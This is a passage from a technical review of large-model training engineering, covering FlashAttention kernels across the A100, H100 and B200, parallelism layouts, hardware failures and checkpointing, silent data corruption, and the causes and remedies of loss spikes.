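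*FlashAttention-2* (mid-2023) states Dao's belief that most large training runs still used exact attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey, credits the FlashAttention family with making exact attention about as fast as approximate methods.

### A new kernel for each chip

The first FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of an A100's peak speed, while plain matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplications but only 19.5 trillion outside them, so each operation outside them takes 16 times as long. Dao removed some of these slower operations, for example by dividing by the row total once at the end rather than after every tile.

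The old kernel also assigned each head to a single processor, which left many processors idle when long texts allowed few heads to run at once. The new one splits a head among several processors. Dao credits this idea to Phil Tillet, who had implemented it in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. FlashAttention-2 reached 50–73% of the GPU's peak throughput.

On the next chip, the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed, partly because it used the older chip's instructions. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) identified a deeper problem. The H100 has separate circuits for matrix multiplication and for the exponentials in the softmax, and they can work at the same time, but FlashAttention-2 used them in turn. The new kernel alternates two groups of threads, so one calculates exponentials while the other uses the matrix circuits. In one test this schedule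 raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to 620–640 trillion.

NVIDIA's B200 then doubled the matrix speed of each processor without speeding up the exponentials or the fast memory. For a tile of 128 × 128 scores, the matrix multiplications now take 1,024 clock cycles, the same as the exponentials. FlashAttention-3 didn't run on the B200. Developers of PyTorch, the main software framework for training neural networks, explain that NVIDIA had replaced the H100's matrix instructions with new ones that use a different on-chip memory.

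*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moves 10–25% of the exponentials from the chip's dedicated circuits to its ordinary multiply-and-add circuits, which approximate them with a short polynomial. The approximation can be off by 0.009%, about 600 times the error of the dedicated circuits. This hardly matters because the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which can introduce an error of 0.39%. The kernel still computes every score, but the last digits of its results can differ from an older kernel's.

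| Kernel | Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Kernel's best speed | Share of peak | Previous kernel on this chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% | 35% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% | doesn't run |

The best kernel's speed rose sevenfold over these three chips, almost exactly in line with peak speed. Byrnes doesn't count regaining lost utilisation as algorithmic progress, so nearly all of this gain would count as chip progress under his accounting. The last column suggests how much of the gain developers would have lost by keeping their old kernels.

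That comparison overstates FlashAttention's contribution, though, because NVIDIA writes attention kernels too. FlashAttention-4's forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times faster than version 9.13 of NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA then adopted many of the same techniques, and newer versions of its library are about as fast.

Further gains on the same chip have been small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that uses, among other changes, a softmax that needs less computation. On the B200, it was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass of the kind of attention that language models use. NVIDIA has also eased the bottleneck in hardware. The B300 calculates twice as many exponentials per clock cycle as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes 4-bit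 and 8-bit attention kernels.

Engineers have to repeat this work for each new chip. In September 2026, Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* described the company's first matrix-multiplication kernels for NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin. Some of this work may become automatic. *AVO* (2026) describes a system that searches for better attention kernels by itself.

### Kernel fusion and compilers

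FlashAttention uses kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that the chip loads the data once and doesn't write intermediate results to main memory. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for the chip, can fuse many simple operations automatically, but for attention, people had to rearrange the calculation first. Dao and colleagues listed this as a limitation, since every new variant of attention needed its own handwritten kernel, which might not work on other chips.

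Newer tools have made attention kernels easier to write. FlashAttention-4 uses a language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, against 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3's, so engineers can try changes much faster. More convenient tools can still produce slower kernels. On the B200, Triton's attention kernel was 2.1 to 2.7 times slower than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass. Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in an extension of Triton, which suggests that higher-level tools can catch up when engineers control enough of the details.

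DeepSeek needed many such kernels because its V4 models would otherwise have run as hundreds of small operations. Its engineers replaced most of these with fused kernels written in TileLang, another specialised language. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes a delay on the CPU, which checks the data's type and shape before each kernel starts. In ordinary Python, these checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds. DeepSeek had the compiler generate faster code for them, which cut the time to less than one microsecond per call.

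The saving matters most for short kernels. If the GPU has to wait for a 100-microsecond check, the check doubles the time of a 100-microsecond kernel but adds only 1% to a 10-millisecond one. DeepSeek has continued to fuse operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one fused kernel halved the memory traffic of the four kernels it replaced.

### Cheaper training and longer texts

Faster attention makes training cheaper at a given text length, and it also makes longer texts affordable. Dao's measurements for a GPT-style model with 2.7 billion parameters show both effects, in trillions of operations per second on each A100:

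| Text length | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
| 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

The total gain was 1.4-fold at 2,000 tokens, which Dao described as the standard limit at the time. It rose to 2.8-fold at 8,000 tokens because attention takes up more of the work when texts are long. The 1.4-fold gain is the better guide to how much money developers saved on the models they were already training, since the larger figure overstates the saving if few of them would have trained on such long texts without the new kernels.

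Developers can also use the speedup to train a better model. Training GPT-2 small on texts of 1,000 tokens took 4.7 days with Megatron-LM and 2.7 with FlashAttention. With texts four times as long, FlashAttention took 3.6 days, still less than Megatron-LM needed for the short ones. The longer texts lowered the model's perplexity (e to the power of its loss) from 18.2 to 17.5.

Before FlashAttention, memory limited text length more than running time did. In Dao and colleagues' tests, PyTorch's standard attention ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while FlashAttention handled 65,536. Its running time still grew with the square of the length. Processing 65,536 tokens took about 3,700 times as long as processing 1,024, although the text was only 64 times longer.

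Contexts of a million tokens therefore need methods that also reduce the number of operations, and DeepSeek-V4 does this with a compressed form of attention. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, now that such methods have greatly reduced the arithmetic, storing and moving data have again become more prominent bottlenecks.

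## Spreading one model over thousands of chips

Shorter numbers and better kernels speed up each chip, but a frontier model doesn't fit on one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and everything is kept in FP32, at 4 bytes per number. The weights take 4 terabytes and the gradients another 4. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, which take 8 more. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 114 H200s just to hold the 16 terabytes of training state.

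Training also requires memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the total memory at about 12.9 terabytes, of which 5.6 are intermediate results for texts of 8,000 tokens.

Engineers have several ways to divide all this among chips, and large runs combine them. Each one costs communication.

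### Dividing the batch

In data parallelism, each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the chips sum their gradients over the network so that every copy makes the same update. Speed grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, but memory use per chip doesn't shrink, so data parallelism alone can't train a model too big for one chip. The batch size also limits the number of copies, since 1,200 texts per step can occupy at most 1,200 copies.

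ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues published in 2020, removes the duplicate storage. In its fullest form, ZeRO-3, each chip permanently keeps only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser records. Just before a layer runs, the chips exchange slices so that each briefly has the whole layer, then discard the slices they received. Spread over 1,000 chips, the 16 terabytes in the example come to 16 gigabytes per chip. PyTorch's version is called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

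The drawback is that the chips must collect every layer's weights twice per step, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Software can avoid the delay by fetching the next layer's weights while the chip computes the current layer. But the traffic depends on the number of weights, while the arithmetic depends on the number of tokens, so a chip with too few tokens finishes computing before the next weights arrive and has to wait. As tokens per chip decrease, this happens sooner in mixture-of-experts models.

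### Dividing the model

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix by rows or columns, so that every chip calculates part of every layer. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM (2019) established the method for transformers. The chips must combine their partial results inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so an 80-layer model needs at least 160 exchanges per step. Only the fast links inside a server or rack can carry that much traffic. The method also works badly on the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because their matrices are already small and splitting them further leaves each chip with too little arithmetic per exchange.

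Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Google's GPipe (2019) is the usual reference. Chips exchange much less data this way, so slower links are enough, but the last chip sits idle until the first results reach it. Engineers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With four groups of layers and four pieces, a pass takes seven time slots and each chip works in four of them, so it is idle 43% of the time. With 36 pieces, the idle share falls to 8%, which is why pipelines need large batches.

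Expert parallelism, which Google's GShard introduced, applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips, keeping each expert whole. In every mixture-of-experts layer, chips send each token to those holding its chosen experts, then send the results back. This communication slows down when the experts no longer fit within one server, because the links between servers are much slower. In models like DeepSeek-V3, it can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation, according to *Megatron Core*'s developers.

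Communication also slows the serving of such models. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of DeepSeek-V3 on 128 GPUs in which expert traffic took about 60% of each layer's time, and still 32% after engineers overlapped it with arithmetic. The paper proposes sending only a compressed difference from an earlier layer's data. This cut traffic between servers by 58% and raised throughput by 22.6% on a smaller model, but the average test score fell by 3.8 percentage points, so the method changes the model as well as the system that runs it.

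Context parallelism splits a long text across chips, and each chip gets the keys and values it needs for attention from the others. Memory for intermediate results grows with text length, so the split is worth the extra communication only when texts are long. Giving each chip one continuous part of the text also wastes time, because later tokens attend to more text than earlier ones and the chips end up with unequal work. Beam's engineers balanced the work by pairing early and late chunks. With two chips, they would cut a text into four chunks and give the first and last to one chip and the middle two to the other.

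Attention and expert layers therefore work best with different layouts. Older software required the same layout for both, and it could spread the experts over at most as many chips as there were data-parallel copies. In an example from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a 256-GPU run with this limit could spread each layer's experts over 8 chips. Separate layouts raise this to 64.

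### A real layout

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 375-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its servers hold eight H200s each. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes about 6 terabytes, which requires the memory of 44 H200s.

The engineers used tensor and expert parallelism inside each server. Each layer with experts has 192, so each of the server's eight chips holds 24, and all traffic between experts stays on NVLink. Across servers they used ZeRO-3, because its communication overlaps more easily with computation. They added four-way context parallelism only when training on 512,000-token texts.

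They used no pipeline parallelism, following their experience with an earlier dense model of 70 billion parameters, described in the Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-V2* (2025). That run had only 1,200 texts per step, or three for each group of eight chips, and a batch that small would have left a pipeline idle much of the time. Tensor parallelism needs more communication, but it saved much more memory when combined with a related technique that also splits the intermediate results. The H200's larger memory then made the pipeline unnecessary.

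Beam's engineers had different hardware, with NVLink connecting all 72 GPUs in each rack, so they could spread experts over a whole rack without using the slower network. They trained on 64 of the 72 and kept the other eight as spares, which usually ran less urgent work. The best layout depends on how many chips the fast links connect and how much memory each chip has, so engineers have to revisit it when they change hardware.

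### Hiding traffic behind arithmetic

A chip can send data while it calculates, so traffic adds no time if it finishes first. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's engineers work out when that is possible for experts. Let a chip perform C operations and transfer B bytes per second. If a piece of work needs V_comp operations and V_comm bytes, the traffic hides completely when

V_comm / B ≤ V_comp / C, or equivalently C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm.

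Suppose a list of h numbers represents each token and an expert's internal width is d. The expert uses three matrices of size h × d, with one multiplication and one addition per entry, which makes 6hd operations. The token travels to the expert in FP8, taking h bytes, and the result returns in BF16, taking 2h. The ratio is 6hd / 3h = 2d. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, d is 3,072, so the condition is

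C / B ≤ 6,144 operations per byte.

An H100 can do about 1,100 BF16 operations in the time NVLink carries one byte, which is well within the limit. For InfiniBand, the figure is about 19,800, more than three times the limit. Real chips run below their peak speed, which makes the limit easier to meet, and DeepSeek found that communication within a layer took less time than computation. Narrower experts lower the limit. K2-Horizon's experts are 1,792 wide, so its limit would be 3,584 with the same number formats.

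Meeting the condition makes it possible to hide communication behind computation, but engineers still have to write software that does it. DeepSeek's kernel divides the experts into small waves. While the chip calculates one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. Compared with strong baselines that didn't fuse these steps, the kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times faster on general inference workloads, and up to 1.96 times faster where quick responses mattered most. DeepSeek measured these speedups in inference, and they may not carry over to training, which also has a backward pass.

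Overlapping communication with computation can fail for mundane reasons. On Beam, the kernel for a simple normalisation operation occupied so many of each GPU's processors that the communication kernels had to wait. Replacing that kernel cut the time per step by 10%.

### Failures

In most large runs, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops them all. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still kept its goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, above 90%.

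With eight GPUs per server, that run had about 3.8 interruptions per thousand servers a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 per thousand servers a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU arithmetic fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and removed misbehaving GPUs more aggressively. Memory faults became the most common, at 23%. Goodput was 95–97%, so better reliability could add at most about 5% at that size.

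The same approach breaks down at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Restarts also take longer with more GPUs. Setting up the connections between them took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000.

FSDP keeps only one copy of each weight, so losing a GPU means losing part of the model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) gives this as the reason Meta changed its layout. In the new layout, each group of several thousand GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, sharded across its GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training.

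The model has changed in the meantime, so the restarted group copies the weights from healthy groups while they run one more step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same total gradient as the other groups and makes the same update, so its weights match theirs again.

In a test on 98,000 GPUs, letting training continue without a failed group of GPUs cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3. It also raised goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 44% to 80%, a 1.8-fold gain with the same number of operations per token. Steps with a missing group use less data. Experiments on 256 GPUs suggested that this doesn't significantly hurt the final model, but nobody has compared full 100,000-GPU runs with and without the method.

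### Checkpoints

After a failure, a run normally resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights and optimiser records. Saving often costs time, and saving rarely means repeating more work. If saving takes δ seconds, failures come every M seconds on average and the run saves every T seconds, the fraction of time lost is about

δ / T + T / 2M

because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. This is smallest at T = √(2δM), known as the Young/Daly interval. With a 30-second save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes, and saving and repeated work each cost 3.7%.

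*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that, in training on 504 GPUs, saving checkpoints took less than 0.6% of the time in every phase, while 23 crashes destroyed an average of 0.98 hours of work each. The formula assumes that failures arrive at random, but *PHOENIX* (2026) warns that they can come in bursts. It also reports that runs on around 100,000 GPUs commonly save every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step, which is longer than the average time between failures. A job that had to return to its last checkpoint would often fail again before saving another, and the 44% figure doesn't count the repeated work.

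Saving a checkpoint can take almost no time away from training if the software does it in the background. Beam's checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes, and its engineers saved one every 250 steps. The GPUs copied their data to ordinary memory and went back to training while a separate program wrote it to storage.

Restarting was the expensive part. Beam's run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and it typically took 9.7 minutes to complete a first step again. The GPUs then took about 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed, and 19 times another crash came before they had recovered. (Developers also go back to earlier checkpoints when the loss spikes, even if no hardware has failed.)

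For the last fifth of the run, the engineers relaunched with several fixes, including better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and stricter hardware checks. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% on the same model and the same number of GPUs. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, although the 73.2% figure also reflects time when the company used the cluster for other things.

### Silent data corruption

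Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that these errors could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026).

Numerical errors and silent corruption are rare but slow to diagnose. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, they caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers now look for bad servers by running the same training calculation several times, with all randomness removed, and comparing the results.

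*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that a local fault could produce invalid numbers, a brief spike in the loss or a lasting change in the parameters. Its method checks for suspicious updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but developers worry most about such faults in far larger models. The size of the first error is a poor guide to the damage, since *TrainSDC* found that some large errors fade while other errors keep biasing later updates.

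### How close large runs get to peak speed

In an older run, ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs while training dense models of 175 billion parameters, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Beam's steady 21% in 2026 is not directly comparable, because Beam is a sparse model. By NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in the largest Llama 3 model, which is dense, and less than half in DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse. The rest goes to work such as routing and rearranging tokens, which adds almost nothing to the useful operation count.

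Sparsity probably doesn't explain all of Beam's 21% utilisation, which works out at about 470 trillion operations per second per GPU. NVIDIA's tuned benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,233 trillion on the GB300, though the two models are similarly sparse. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as any one token uses, and Beam has about 21 times as many. Some of the gap may come from number formats, because Beam was trained mostly in BF16 and NVIDIA's software supports shorter ones. Beam's training run also had to last three weeks, which a benchmark doesn't.

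Utilisation fell further when Beam's developers moved to longer texts, to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that drop may come from how they count useful operations, which leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys.

Beam averaged 18% utilisation and 77% goodput in pretraining. Multiplying the two gives the share of the GPUs' theoretical capacity that went into the final model, about 14%. Dividing the run's total operations by what 6,144 GPUs could have done in 21.9 days gives nearly the same answer, about 13%.

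Some papers instead report scaling efficiency, which compares the speed per chip of a large run with that of a smaller one. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% efficiency in going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on the Aurora supercomputer, so 32 times as many tiles gave roughly 29 times the speed. High scaling efficiency is weak evidence of high utilisation, because the smaller run may already use its chips poorly.

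In tests on 64 GPUs, Sarkar and colleagues found that, for much of training, a mixture-of-experts design with 5.6 billion active parameters needed fewer operations to reach a given loss than one with 7 to 8.5 billion. But the first design also had lower utilisation, and its advantage disappeared when they divided the operation counts by each run's measured utilisation.

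## Loss spikes and the know-how of keeping a run alive

A training run can go wrong even when every chip works. The loss normally falls slowly as the model learns, with small fluctuations from step to step. Sometimes it jumps, which developers call a loss spike. Some spikes disappear within a few steps, but others ruin the model.

### Brief, wide and terminal spikes

K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had many loss spikes during pretraining. In one brief spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In a wide one, it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers rolled the run back about 2,100 steps, and the loss behaved normally when training reached the same point again. In a terminal spike, the loss never recovers, and this can happen late, when the developers have already spent most of their budget.

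The Institute of Foundation Models, which trained K2-Horizon, identifies spikes by comparing each step's loss with recent ones:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The rolling median is the middle value of the loss over the last 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between the loss and that median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A few extreme values barely change either one, so one spike doesn't hide the next. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The one-step spike to 1.07 had a z of about 15, so a typical fluctuation was about 0.012.

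The rule for restarting a run is cruder. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checks the recent step losses and restarts the run from a checkpoint if ten in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. It therefore ignores brief spikes, which usually set the run back less than a restart would.

Researchers disagree about whether brief spikes do lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), on language models trained partly on biological sequences, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds about the same loss on held-out data. But *SPAM* (2025), which studies models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, reports that even small bumps in the loss harm training. There is more agreement about wide spikes. The engineers of K2-V2, K2-Horizon's predecessor, rolled back wide spikes because they had sometimes seen such spikes hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

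### Proposed causes

A logit is a score that a softmax turns into a probability or a weight. Attention produces one for each pair of tokens, and the output layer produces one for each token in the vocabulary. Developers of large models had reported that both kinds of logit grew out of control before training broke down. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) shows that the same problems appear in small models when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is high, and that the remedies from the large runs work there too.

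Another possible cause of loss spikes is the optimiser Adam. It divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, which it estimates from a running average of squared gradients called the second moment. This average can lag behind a sudden change. Suppose a gradient has been 1 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, a common setting, the update ten steps later is about 4.9 times its usual size. If it keeps 95%, as in K2-Horizon, the update is only about 1.1 times as large as usual.

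Oversized updates can overshoot and raise the loss. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a steep valley. In the simplest version, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the valley. If ηλ is 0.5, the distance halves. If ηλ is 2.1, the model lands on the opposite side, 10% further from the floor, and the next step takes it further still.

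Some evidence supports the lag explanation. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that changes the batch size during training, attributes its most visible spikes to this lag because they came just as the batch size and learning rate went up. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which the loss never recovered. The developers stopped them by lowering the percentage that the average keeps and moving the normalisation inside each layer, but they made both changes together, so it's hard to tell which one mattered.

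*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and attributes the instability to Adam itself, on the grounds that it was the only thing all the large training experiments had in common. This isn't a strong argument, since large runs that went well would have used Adam too. *EnergyCal* (2026) studies spikes in mixture-of-experts models trained with a newer family of optimisers, Muon, so Adam can't easily be the whole story. (Developers often use Muon only for the middle layers and leave the output layer to Adam.)

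Bad data sometimes causes loss spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to texts with very little variety, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. *TokenSmith* (2025) reports that the OLMo developers also found repeated phrases in the batches that set off their spikes.

But the same data often causes no trouble in other circumstances. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 spikes during training. When its developers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. The developers suspected that the spikes came from a rare combination of a particular batch and a particular optimiser state.

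K2-Horizon's smaller models also show that the batches alone don't determine how often a run spikes. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller one had 403 spikes on the way to its final version and the larger one had 100. Another pair trained on identical batches had 225 and 30. The models differ in both size and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

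*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines single tokens during a spike. In one text, a small model had to predict "ery" after "Command", to make "Commandery". It gave nearly all the probability to the unrelated token "ible", and its loss on "ery" was 610, compared with about 10.8 for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Replacing the ordinary word "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7.

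### How the fixes work

QK-norm limits how large attention logits can grow by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. That dot product is the logit, and it can't exceed the query's length times the key's length.

For the output logits, PaLM's developers introduced z-loss, an extra penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z is the sum of e raised to each output logit. If every logit rises by 100, the model's predictions stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But log Z rises by 100. If log Z started at zero, the penalty on it then adds 1 to the total loss, so training pushes the logits back down.

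Gradient clipping limits the size of a single update. If the overall length of the gradient exceeds a threshold, the software scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. K2-Horizon's largest model used a threshold of 1.0. Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second, and the loss still spiked often.

*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fixed clipping threshold can miss abnormal gradients later in training, when typical gradients are smaller. Early on, typical gradients might have length 0.8, so a threshold of 1.0 catches one of 1.2. Later, typical gradients might have length 0.2, and the same threshold lets through one of 0.9. The paper's method instead compares each gradient with recent ones and shrinks any that is more than 2.5 standard deviations above their average. It cuts larger outliers more severely,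 so a gradient 5 standard deviations above the average ends up 1.25 above. On a 1-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, training diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed threshold, but stayed stable with the new method.

Developers can also discard the batch. PaLM's developers restarted from about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the 200 to 500 batches around it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on Ant Group's Ling models, describes a procedure that uses less compute. When a wide spike first appears, the software skips the update, saves the batch and tries the step again. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step. Ling's developers report no wide spikes or divergence after combining this procedure with z-loss on the router and other measures, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

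Skipping batches works less well if the model is already fragile. Chen and colleagues skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimiser state, but more spikes soon followed. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

### Rounding errors and delayed failure

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to explain "time bombs", their name for terminal spikes that appear only after long training. They trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at unusually high learning rates, all with QK-norm, so attention logits couldn't be responsible. In one experiment, they trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times what a well-known rule recommends for that size. Two runs with different learning rates looked nearly identical for most of training.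 Then the loss in the run with the higher rate began to rise and never came back down.

The average output logit drifted further from zero before such failures, and Adam helps explain why. Suppose a model gives the three tokens in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the third is correct. The errors are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, which sum to zero, so a plain update would not change the average logit. Adam divides each token's update by that token's typical gradient size. If the typical sizes are also 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, two logits fall and one rises by the same amount, so the average falls. These shifts can build up over many steps.

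In exact arithmetic, this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients of the prediction loss. BF16, however, rounds large numbers coarsely. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 values of that size are 8 apart, so both round to −1,024 and both probabilities become 0.5. Subtracting the largest logit before the softmax can't restore the difference that rounding erased.

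To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues changed only the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models, which they trained on 16 billion tokens. One version used FP32 throughout that layer. Another used ordinary mixed precision, and the last one used BF16 without an FP32 master copy. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate (a dash marks a combination without a reported result):

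| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 with FP32 master copy | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 only | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest rate, the BF16-only runs failed earliest and the mixed-precision runs failed later. The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs stayed stable. In the BF16 runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. This is good evidence that rounding turns logit growth into a failure, because the experiment changed only the precision.

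Computing the output layer in FP32 takes a lot of compute because it is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model, so Chen and colleagues compared three remedies that need less. z-loss penalises the drift, and μ-centering subtracts the average row from the output matrix after every update. The method they propose uses SGD with momentum for the output layer only. This older optimiser doesn't cause the drift because it doesn't rescale each parameter separately. All three remedies kept the rounding error small and prevented the failures in the 28-million-parameter models.

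Using SGD on the output layer worked best at extreme learning rates. At a rate of 0.3, the 404-million-parameter model finished with a loss of 3.17 with SGD, 6.59 with z-loss and 28.2 with Adam alone, the last far worse than random guessing. When the output layer used only BF16, the model learned more slowly with SGD than with the other remedies and ended with a higher loss.

It is less clear how often time bombs threaten real runs. With ordinary mixed precision, they appeared only at learning rates of 0.03 or more, while K2-Horizon's models peaked between 0.00014 and 0.0008. Small models tolerate higher rates than large ones, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap. K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model also trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, against about 570 in the precision experiment, and its developers rolled it back only once, so long training alone evidently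 doesn't set off a time bomb. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to large models at normal learning rates.

### K2-Horizon's record

The Institute of Foundation Models has published counts for six pretraining runs, including events on branches its engineers later discarded. A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint before the latest one, which is at most 250 steps old.

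| Model | Steps | Spikes on the path to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B (MoE) | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B (MoE), phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
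| 375B (MoE), phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The final loss curve of the 375B model leaves out most of the first phase's spikes, because 69% of them happened on branches that the engineers discarded. Across both phases, the engineers rolled back 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike.

These counts give a range for the compute lost. Every rollback discarded more than 250 steps, and the deepest rollbacks in the two phases discarded 4,217 and 3,761, so the total was at least about 17,500 steps, or 3.9% of the 450,000 in the finished run. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the total would have been about 164,000 steps, or 36%. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower end, though restarts from the latest checkpoint add to it. Spikes can also cause long delays without many rollbacks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter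 model whose developers spent 30 extra days dealing with them.

The engineers couldn't have predicted most of these spikes. They tested whether the gradient norm gave any warning and found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. That is so close to the start that the rise in the norm may already be part of the spike.

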